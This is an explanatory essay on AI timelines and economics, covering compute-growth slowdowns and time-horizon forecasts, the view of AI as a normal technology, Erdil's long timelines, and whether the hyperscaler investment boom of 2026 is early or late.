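Gains from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which models learn from text, did not stop either. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after this stage. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, their scores barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

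Reinforcement learning supports the case for a slowdown in another way. In 2024 it took a tiny fraction of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than their total compute. It now takes more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. According to 80,000 Hours, the arrival of reinforcement learning cut the doubling time of METR's time horizons from seven months to four. If that speedup came from reinforcement learning's rising share of compute, it could fade even before compute growth slows.

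### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how much slower compute growth would slow the models themselves. They start by assuming that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute,

Y = F(A · C),

where C is training compute, A is the gain from better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. In terms of yearly growth rates, written g, this becomes

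g_Y = γ · (g_C + g_A).

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Algorithms also have to come from somewhere. For this the model uses the same research equation as Whitfill and Wu, with experiment compute E as the only input:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · E^λ.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, θ · A^(φ−1) · E^λ. More experiments raise it. Past progress lowers it, because φ is below 1 and ideas get harder to find. When E grows steadily, the two effects come into balance, and the growth rate stays constant at

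g_A = r · g_E, where r is again λ/(1 − φ).

So algorithms improve steadily only as long as experiment compute keeps multiplying. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, the two results combine into

g_Y = γ · (1 + r) · g.

OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The rates are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute means that it doubles each year instead of quadrupling.

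Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models within each family differ in compute but not in algorithms. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and for 95% after they corrected for models trained on too little text for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

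That is moderate support for half of the theory. The data cover only two families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The line also bends down slightly at the top. If that bend is real, a slowdown in computing growth would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. The test doesn't cover the other half of the theory, the claim that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress.

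Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend implies. The second delay is longer because the 80% horizon has further to grow, so more of that growth would happen after the slowdown begins.

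Recent progress shortens that delay considerably. 80,000 Hours gives an 80% horizon of about three hours in September 2026. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take another 5.8 doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would reach that horizon in early 2030, well into the projected slowdown. At four months per doubling, they would reach it in August 2028, about when the slowdown is projected to start.

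The same arithmetic shows what a slowdown would do to the 50% horizon. Take a model at 16 hours, the most that METR could measure reliably in May 2026. To reach a working month it needs

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.38 doublings.

At four months each, that takes 13.5 months. If the growth rate of compute halves, it takes 27 months. If compute grows 1.5-fold each year instead of tripling, it takes about 37 months.

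These figures are less precise than they look. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human working times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the true starting point were 7 hours instead of 16, the first result would rise from 13.5 months to about 18. Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Some past doublings therefore required little increase in ability. METR itself reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the relevant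 abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### If research labor matters too

The proportional result depends on the assumption that experiment compute, not research labor, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the assumption as plausible and convenient, and add that the model holds only until such a singularity begins.

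Including human researchers in the model changes the result little. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let both labor and compute contribute, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If companies that buy fewer chips also hire fewer people, the slowdown moves back toward 50%.

Using AI systems as researchers could change a lot, because their number isn't limited to growing 1.6-fold a year. If compute had been quadrupling each year and now only doubled, research labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to make up the difference, according to the appendix's formula. No company can hire that fast, but one whose models do the research might be able to add labor at that rate for a time. The formula also assumes that labor can partly replace experiments, and the original result still holds if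 it can't.

Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that labor matters. In *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the doubling of Anthropic's pace. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, this could not have happened unless Anthropic's experiment compute had grown much faster than its training compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Researchers who thought compute was the only limit would not have offered any. Still, the question was hypothetical, and three months is too short to show whether labor can make up for scarce chips over several years.

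### Why much of the chance falls before 2030

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilization on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. If it depends on reaching some unknown level of effective compute, it is most likely to arrive while effective compute is growing fastest.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the required level of effective compute is equally likely to lie in each of the next ten tenfold steps. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it covers 1.08 steps, so the chance of reaching the required level is about 11% each year. If compute instead grows only 1.5-fold a year, and r is 0.95, the value Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, algorithms would eventually improve about 1.5-fold a year as well. Effective compute would then grow 2.2-fold a year, which is a third of a step, and the yearly chance would fall to about 3.4%.

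80,000 Hours reasons in much the same way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. It expects 2028 to 2032 to be decisive because by then either AI will earn enough to pay for its next expansion and do enough research to replace scarce researchers, or progress will slow. In October 2026 the guide's author gave very rough odds of 40% for transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a slower path that arrives before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including a wait of decades. The author says these odds can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

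If "the next few years" means 2027 to 2029, those odds amount to 13 percentage points a year through 2029 and 5 points a year from 2030 to 2035. The drop is smaller for someone planning in 2030. If nothing transformative has happened by then, the chance in each following year is still about 11%, compared with 16% a year before 2030.

The peak would be lower if a war over Taiwan or a financial crisis interrupted investment in the next few years. It would be broader if researchers found another method as productive as reinforcement learning, and 80,000 Hours expects them to find at least one by 2030. AI may also be missing something other than compute. Some skeptics think it can learn many jobs only from years of data gathered in real workplaces, or only after a breakthrough that lets models keep learning as they work. If they are right, the years after 2030 could matter as much as the years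 before.

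## The view that AI will change society over decades

Researchers who expect society to adapt to AI over decades think adoption will last by far the longest of the three expansions. The best-known statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

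### From a better model to a changed workplace

Narayanan divides the path from a new method to a changed economy into four stages. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk he gave to machine-learning researchers in July, he used programming as his example. First, researchers improve the models. Second, companies build products, such as coding agents, that let workers use the models' abilities. Third, early adopters try the products. Many programmers began by letting AI write code with little checking and later worked out more careful methods. Fourth, organizations adapt by rearranging themselves around the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has not really started even in programming.

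He guesses that adaptation there might end mass-market software. If AI could write very large programs without serious faults, a company might have custom software written instead of buying a product that millions of others use. Software companies might then lose their purpose. He expects such changes to be slow because they depend on people and organizations.

The stages move at different speeds, so the first can progress quickly while the fourth progresses slowly. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after the essay, they wrote that readers who had come to agree with the essay because of GPT-5 might have misunderstood its thesis.

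They restated their position in November 2026, when they founded a research organization with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They doubt it can yet, partly because expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote for one of their tests. In July, Narayanan had said that his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. That is a large exception, since the AI Futures Project expects such a break to begin in 2027.

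Kapoor and colleagues still hold that the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. In medicine, for instance, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They regard that delay as a problem to work on, perhaps by testing drugs in computer simulations or by reforming the regulators. So how long the expansion lasts depends partly on what governments and professions choose to do.

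### Electricity and computers

Before electricity, one large steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through belts and gears. Factory owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power without changing anything else, which did not work well. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the assembly line, using the fact that electric power can be delivered wherever there is a machine. They also had to hire and train workers differently, and countries needed new labor laws. Narayanan says the whole process took 40 years.

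Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did not pick up until around 1995. Even in 1998, when the boom was well under way, the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, as Smith (2026) recalls in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*.

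The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting.

| Technology | Starting point | Years until productivity growth rose |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | First public power stations, 1882 | about 40 |
| Computers | First commercial computers, 1951 | about 44 |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | about 24 |
| Computers | IBM's personal computer, 1981 | about 14 |

Counting these delays from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives dates between 2036 and 2066. Two technologies are a very small sample, though, and generative AI has the advantage of running on computers and phones that people already own. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a series of national surveys, generative AI reached a similar level of use at work in a third of the time personal computers took. If adaptation also took a third of the time, the range would be 2027 to 2037. But trying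 a new tool is much easier than reorganizing a company, so early use may be weak evidence about the fourth stage.

### The economy so far

Many Americans use AI at work, but few use it for much of their work. Gallup found that 52% of US workers used it in the second quarter of 2026 and 15% used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The Harvard tracker's figure for generative AI is lower, at 40.5% in August 2026. Workers used it in 5.3% of all working hours, and it saved them 2.1% of all working hours. If users work average hours, the average user spends about 13% of the week with AI and saves about 5%.

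Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call this adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in very many occupations use generative AI, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do the task use AI for it. Even for the most common uses, such as preparing research reports, the share is about 60%, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. In a February 2026 Gallup survey, covered in TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*, only about one in ten employees at organizations adopting AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. These findings fit Narayanan's account of a third stage without a fourth.

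It is hard to tell whether AI use is getting deeper. In August the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog said that the share of hours with AI and the time saved were rising steadily. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts AI use at 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, slightly more than the tracker's 5.3% of hours eight months later. Hours and tasks may not be comparable.

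The effects on jobs and productivity are small so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with analysis mostly from June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found some effect on young workers and a few narrow occupations. They found that US productivity growth has risen mostly for reasons that predate generative AI, but they still think large and lasting gains are likely. Executives surveyed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) in *AI, Productivity, and Work* reported higher productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived.

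The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, expects little more for a long time. In October 2026 he predicted that AI would add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years, according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. This looks low next to the tracker's figures. Labor earns about 60% of US GDP, so if workers turned all the time they say they save into extra output, GDP would rise by roughly

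2.1% × 0.6 ≈ 1.3%,

which is most of Acemoglu's ten-year gain. Either workers overestimate the time they save, or they don't use it to produce more, or his forecast is too cautious.

The boom has clearly affected demand. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the US economy would look like without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imports, which do not add to US GDP. The buildout alone therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The buildout and the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

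None of this is evidence that AI makes the economy more productive. Furman's simulation leaves out productivity gains, and he calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". If spending on data centers stays at the 1.6% of GDP above trend that he expects by the end of 2026, the buildout's effect on GDP would reach 0.45% by the end of 2028. If spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the effect would be about 0.7%. If the buildout and the gains in AI share prices both disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second.

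### Erdil's route to a late date

Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI and now at Google DeepMind, also has long timelines, but for different reasons. He expects AI to eventually automate nearly all work and make the economy grow explosively. He thinks this will take a long time because AI still lacks many abilities and because replacing human workers would take an enormous amount of hardware.

In an interview with Patel in April 2025, Erdil and his business partner Tamay Besiroglu said AI had gained a major new ability about every three years, such as playing complex games, using language or reasoning, each with roughly a thousandfold increase in training compute. They thought AI still needed several more, including the ability to pursue a goal coherently over a long time, but that compute could increase only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before data centers, power plants and chip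 factories took a sizable share of the world's economic output. At that rate, more compute would bring one more major ability and perhaps the beginnings of another.

The hardware argument compares the computing power of AI chips with that of human brains. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces. He put a brain at about 10^15 calculations per second, so 8 billion brains do about 8 × 10^24. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips could do about 4 × 10^21, about a two-thousandth as many. Erdil calculated that AI would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years if chips kept getting cheaper at the current rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them.

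That date depends on a slowdown. If AI compute kept tripling every year, as it was still doing in October 2026, it would match all human brains after

log(2,000) / log(3) ≈ 6.9 years,

or in late 2031.

Erdil's extrapolation of revenue depends on a slowdown too. He estimated that the world pays people about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely, and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that sum. With no slowdown, it would take seven to eight years. He thought it more plausible that growth would slow by about 30% with each doubling, since internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew far more slowly. Seven doublings would take seven years at a constant rate of one a year, but 26 years if each took 1/0.7 times as long as the last. The leading AI companies' revenue has more than tripled every year so far, which counts against an early slowdown.

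Erdil's forecasts have moved closer to those of his opponents. In April 2025, his median for the full automation of remote work was about 2045, with a 30% chance within ten years. On November 27, 2026, his median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In 2025, he gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within a decade without many more chips. He now gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years.

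In 2025 Besiroglu, who broadly shares Erdil's view, said he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish an arbitrary video game it had never seen. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online game store, in 2027, but he evidently thinks it will still lack many other abilities.

### If AI can do the whole job

AI might be able to run factories and offices without people, which neither electricity nor the computers of 1990 could do. A new company could then use AI for nearly everything from its first day and take customers from older firms that reorganize slowly. One speaker on an Epoch AI podcast about AI in 2040 said that AI was already spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks had not appeared.

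How soon this could happen depends on how well AI works alone. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that output in every major sector would still fall by 100% if people stopped working. She defines *adequacy* as the first point at which machines could produce anything at all without people, though output would still collapse if people left then. She sets a much higher threshold for fully automated AI research, which requires that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. Between these two thresholds, a company does better if it keeps its people and fits AI in around them, which still requires slow reorganization.

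Narayanan answers that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement and did not get one. He thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Erdil and Besiroglu add that jobs involve more than outsiders see. Travel agents, for example, spend little of their time booking flights. Even a company without employees would need licenses, insurance and customers who trust it, and a drug company run by AI would still have to wait for its clinical trials.

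These answers are convincing for medicine or construction but much less so for software, which a new company can write and deliver without building anything physical. They are weakest for AI research, because a few companies do most of it and have strong reasons to reorganize quickly. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not stop a feedback loop inside those companies. If the loop produced AI far better than any expert at designing robots or running a business, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to what came next.

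### Predictions for 2027–2030

If society takes decades to adapt to AI, growth and employment could stay within their usual range even if models keep improving through 2030 and AI takes over most AI research. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion predict much larger changes soon after AI overtakes human experts. Those who stress the limits of compute also tend to expect modest economic effects at first, but because they expect the models themselves to improve more slowly.

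The lack of large effects so far does little to decide between these views. Todd, who takes short timelines seriously, points out that he and most other forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. A better test would begin once companies can buy AI that does most remote jobs as well as people. If such AI were available in 2028 and office employment were still close to normal in 2030, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Their view would be wrong if companies run mostly by AI had taken over whole industries by then.

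Productivity growth is a second test. The computer boom roughly doubled US productivity growth, to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. A similar rise by 2030 would come eight years after ChatGPT, sooner than any of the delays in the table. It would still resemble the effects of earlier technologies, unlike growth of 10% a year.

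## Is the AI investment boom early or near its end?

If organizations take decades to adapt to AI, investors may wait a long time for the full return on the computing power they are paying for now. Most of the money passes through five American companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Analysts call them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers, which they use themselves or rent to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Wachter and Wachter expect about $755 billion in 2026, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts, and estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027.

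How this spending compares with past booms depends on what one counts. The 2026 figure equals 2.4% of US GDP, well above the telecom boom's peak of about 1.5% in the late 1990s. But it compares worldwide spending with the American economy and includes spending on things like Amazon's warehouses. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counted only AI-related investment in the United States and got about 0.8% of GDP for early 2026. Nangle, in *the AI investment boom represents ~1% of US GDP*, found that AI investment's share of GDP was half that of the dot-com boom and close to that of the shale oil boom of the mid-2010s. British railway building took more than 5% of national income in the late 1840s, so size alone doesn't show that a boom is about to end.

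Analysts do not expect the growth to last. In the consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, spending reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If they are right, investment will stop growing in 2027 without a crash.

### The case for an early stage

Those who think the boom is young point to profits. In *Why the AI capex cycle may just be beginning*, Johnston (2026) argued in June that the investment was creating value, because large technology companies' returns on invested capital had risen along with their spending. Oxford Economics' *Beginning Of The End Or The End Of The Beginning?* (2026) adds that profit margins had not fallen and that share prices had risen because profits grew. In the late 1990s, share prices rose largely because investors paid more for each dollar of profit.

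Sales growth was still speeding up in the autumn. 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that Amazon's third-quarter cloud revenue grew 39% from a year earlier, Microsoft's 48% and Google's 103%. Google's cloud business kept 36% of its revenue as operating profit. Microsoft's customers had signed contracts for another $677 billion of services, 73% more than a year before.

Demand also exceeded supply. Anthropic usually books computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, but its customers wanted more than it had, so it bought $5 billion worth at short notice and at much higher prices. Microsoft spent less than it planned in the third quarter only because outside suppliers delivered late. Johnston contrasts this with 2000, when telecom companies owned large amounts of "dark" fiber, cable that carried no traffic. (How long the shortages of chips and power will last is a separate question.)

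Many people who hold this view gain from the boom. Johnston works for CoBank, which lends to power and communications companies. Oxford Economics sells research to investors. JPMorgan forecasts much higher spending by 2030, and it sells shares and bonds. Amazon's chief executive says cloud revenue could reach a trillion dollars in as little as five years, and Amazon is one of the companies doing the spending. Outsiders can check the reported profits and orders, but not the forecasts.

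The profits are real, but they reflect the spending only after a delay. As Epoch AI explains, a company pays for its chips at once but deducts the cost from profit over the years it uses them. Johnston's figures for returns end in 2025, before the much larger spending of 2026. If companies wrote off that year's $755 billion over four years, their annual costs would rise by about $189 billion. Some orders are also less certain than they look, because they come from AI companies that still depend on investors. For example, the $121 billion that Anthropic has promised Google will become revenue only if Anthropic can pay.

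### The case for a late stage

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centers with cash from their businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that this cash was growing by about 23% a year and capital expenditure by about 70%, so capital expenditure would exceed cash around the third quarter. From January to September the five companies did invest more than they generated, $556.9 billion compared with $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. They cut share buybacks by 83%.

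Individual companies differ widely from these averages. In the third quarter Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left after investment, while Amazon was $33.5 billion short. The rating agency S&P Global expects six large companies, these five and SpaceX, to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. A profitable company can do that for years, but its plans then depend on lenders and shareholders.

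Lenders have supplied a great deal of money. The five hyperscalers sold more than $370 billion of bonds by early November, about a fifth of all borrowing by financially strong US companies, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. Insuring Oracle's debt against default cost a record 3.25% of the insured sum per year in October. Using a broader measure, the Federal Reserve counted over $680 billion of AI-related borrowing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Federal Reserve also counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments.

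Suppliers also help their customers to pay. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, reported that Amazon and three memory-chip makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, took part in a funding round for Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a company that bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make those chips, guarantees $29 billion of that debt. Meta planned a share sale of about $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Such deals can make sense when a supplier knows its customer's business well, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its sales and its investment.

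### Anthropic's filing

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic updated the documents for its first public share sale, which give an unusually detailed view of an AI company's finances. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that revenue grew 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. The nine-month total implies that growth was faster in the second quarter, at about 145%. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the past year rose from about 950 to 11,900.

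After making $974 million on its operations in the second quarter, the company lost $567 million, mainly because of the expensive short-notice computing power. Its net loss for the nine months was about $104 billion. Most of that loss came from changes in the estimated value of notes that investors can convert into shares, and of similar obligations, so it is a poor measure of how the business performed.

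Anthropic had also promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, under contracts that run as late as 2045. The largest sums go to Broadcom ($161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion), according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). About $70 billion is due within a year, which would use up Anthropic's revenue if it stayed at the third quarter's pace of about $68 billion a year. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so an immediate crisis is unlikely. It can afford the commitments if revenue keeps growing quickly for a few more years, but they would endanger its finances if revenue levels off soon.

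### What a data center has to earn

Suppose that a company spends $10 billion on a data center in which, for simplicity, everything lasts four years. Electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, which leaves a margin of 60%. To recover its $10 billion the company needs $2.5 billion a year after running costs, and therefore revenue of

2.5 / 0.6 ≈ $4.2 billion a year.

Investors want a return as well. Wachter and Wachter assume 15% a year for AI. The yearly sum that repays $10 billion over four years with a 15% return is

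10 × 0.15 / (1 − 1.15^−4) ≈ $3.5 billion,

which raises the revenue needed to $5.8 billion a year. The table shows how much depends on the life of the chips and on the margin.

| Life of the chips | Yearly revenue needed at a 60% margin | At a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $7.3 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 4 years | $5.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 6 years | $4.4 billion | $6.6 billion |

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the large companies. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft invested about $288 billion in 2025. With four-year chips and a 60% margin, they would need about $168 billion of additional revenue a year. In the third quarter of 2026, their cloud businesses were earning about $157 billion a year more than twelve months earlier, which is close to the required amount. But the three companies planned to invest about $555 billion in 2026, which would require another $324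 billion a year, about twice the increase they had just achieved. The true requirement is somewhat lower, since buildings outlast chips and some of the money replaces old equipment or pays for warehouses. But AI also accounts for only part of the new cloud revenue.

Pessimists doubt that the chips will earn money for even four years. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* notes that the cost of getting a given result from AI has been falling 50- to 200-fold a year, and argues that existing chips may lose their value before their owners have written them off. But chips improve far more slowly, so most of the fall must come from better models and software, which can often run on older chips too. Old chips also keep their value while Anthropic pays extra for whatever chips it can rent. But if the shortage ends, rents, margins and the useful life of chips would all fall at once.

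### What the spending implies about expectations

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to make sense, rather than forecasting revenue. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter works for the hedge fund Point72.

They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each is

Y = z^(1−α) · K^α,

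where K is capital, z is productivity and α, the share of output that goes to capital, is one third. Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. Companies therefore invest until the last dollar just earns its cost, which for AI is a 15% return plus the 25% of capital that wears out each year. With this equation, the best amount of capital is proportional to z. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, companies want 2.7 times as much capital, and so an observer can work back from their investment to the productivity boom they expect.

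The first number needed is the capital that the AI sector had before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion of 2022 only replaced what wore out, which gives 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. Investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times as much. Call the boom factor B. In the first year companies must replace a quarter of the old capital and expand the total from 1 to B. In each of the next three years they must replace a quarter of the larger total. So

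3.95 = 0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75 · B,

and B is about 2.7. If AI has become less productive than that, the investments lose money. The result depends partly on the estimate for 2027, and if spending stayed at its 2026 level instead, the factor would be 2.4.

Wachter and Wachter next assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030, so a boom may arrive in one of those years, in both or in neither. They chose 50% because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, and did not estimate it from data.

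| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Total GDP gain from AI | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The gains in GDP are much smaller than those in the AI sector because the sector starts at about 3% of the economy. After 2030 the chance of another boom drops to about 4% a year, a figure derived from share prices. "Singularity" here means only two further booms, not AI that improves itself without limit.

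In the moderate scenario, AI is exactly as productive as companies now expect, but investment still ends up 60% below its 2027 level because once companies have the capital they want, they only need to replace what wears out. A sharp fall in chip orders would therefore not prove that AI was less productive than companies had expected.

None of the three scenarios includes bankruptcy. It becomes possible if managers have overestimated the first boom, because their investments would then lose money, share prices would fall and some companies would be unable to pay interest on their debts. Wachter and Wachter give no probability for this, but they note that even sensible managers might invest too much, because each company may be building for a market share that not all of them can win. The required boom, calculated for each company, ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle's higher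 figure is consistent with the high price of insuring its debt.

The model is useful for inferring what companies believe from what they spend, but it cannot test whether those beliefs are correct. Anyone who suspects a bubble can accept every step of the model and still conclude that the companies are wrong about the 2.7 figure.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. On October 29 Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12%, their worst day ever, after weak advertising sales and a cash outflow. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% and closed 11.9% below its October record, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*. Investors cited expensive borrowing, uncertain returns and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections two days earlier, which made government pauses on data center construction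 more likely. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that analysts at UBS thought such pauses could endanger about 30% of the US capacity that companies expected to add in 2028.

On November 25 the Nasdaq briefly stood 20% below its record, according to *Nasdaq sinks about 4 percent* (2026). Anthropic, which had sold its first public shares at $83 the week before, fell to just under $75. New US tariffs unsettled investors that day, but Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG said the real problem was higher interest rates, which undermined confidence in the boom's financing, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). On December 4 Nvidia lost 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly accounts. Investors also learned that OpenAI's revenue had stayed at about $50 billion a year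 for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

The Nasdaq closed that day at 24,187, about 12% below its record and almost exactly where it had been on November 5. It fell 78% after the dot-com boom.

Traders' explanations on the day are weak evidence, because several things usually happen at once. In the data center example, a revenue shortfall matters more than a rise in the return investors demand. If they demanded 17% instead of 15%, the revenue needed would rise by only about 4%, since four years is too short for interest to add up to much. If revenue came in 20% below the break-even level, the return would drop from 15% to under 5%, even if running costs fell in proportion. Higher rates can still seriously hurt companies that must keep borrowing, such as CoreWeave,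 which rents out AI chips. But for the boom as a whole, OpenAI's two flat months are more worrying than the interest rate. They may only mean that customers went to competitors, which is hard to check because Anthropic has not published comparable figures for the same months.

### Would a crash end technical progress?

Investors in railways and telecom networks lost fortunes on assets that stayed useful. British railway shares fell by more than half after 1845, while the network roughly tripled between 1844 and 1850. In the United States, the Northern Pacific Railroad went bankrupt in 1875 but finished its line to the Pacific in 1883. Global Crossing spent billions on a worldwide fiber network and failed in 2002, and a Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Cheap fiber capacity helped later companies offer online video and cloud computing.

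The AI winters were different because funders stopped paying for the research itself. When British funders lost confidence after 1973, or when DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle, researchers had no cheap network to take over. Laboratories needed money for salaries every year, and progress slowed when the funding stopped.

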